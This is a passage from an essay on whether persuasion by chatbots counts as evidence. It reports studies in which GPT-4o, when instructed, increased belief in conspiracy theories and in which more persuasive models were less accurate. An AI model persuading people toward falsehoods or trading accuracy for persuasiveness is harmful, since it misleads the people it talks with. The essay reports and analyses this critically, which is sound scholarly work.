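But facts, or what sound like facts, can also mislead people. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and other colleagues had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with people who were undecided about them. When told to argue for a theory, it raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against. People also rated the chatbot that promoted the theories more favourably than the one that argued against them. A larger study of political persuasion, led by Kobi Hackenburg and published in *Science* in 2025, tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people and found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

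A change of mind is evidence for a conclusion only if the method of persuasion works better for truths than for falsehoods. If a method persuades four listeners in ten whether its conclusion is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1, and its success is no evidence for the conclusion. In the 2026 study, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to spread conspiracy theories. For the same reason, Walter's three claims deserve more weight than an audience's applause, because he can check each of them without Ines present.

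It is unclear how far these results carry over to general AI. Conspiracy theories usually rest on specific claims, such as the temperature at which steel weakens, that a patient opponent can correct. Some doubts about AI can be corrected the same way. For example, someone who thinks that models can only repeat proofs from their training data could learn otherwise in an eight-minute conversation. Searle's followers don't make this kind of mistake, and their view already allows for any fact a chatbot could offer them.

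The quality of a chatbot's arguments is also evidence about whether general AI is achievable. Ben, who doubts that it is, should become a little less doubtful if a chatbot argues unexpectedly well, even if it argues that machines cannot reason.
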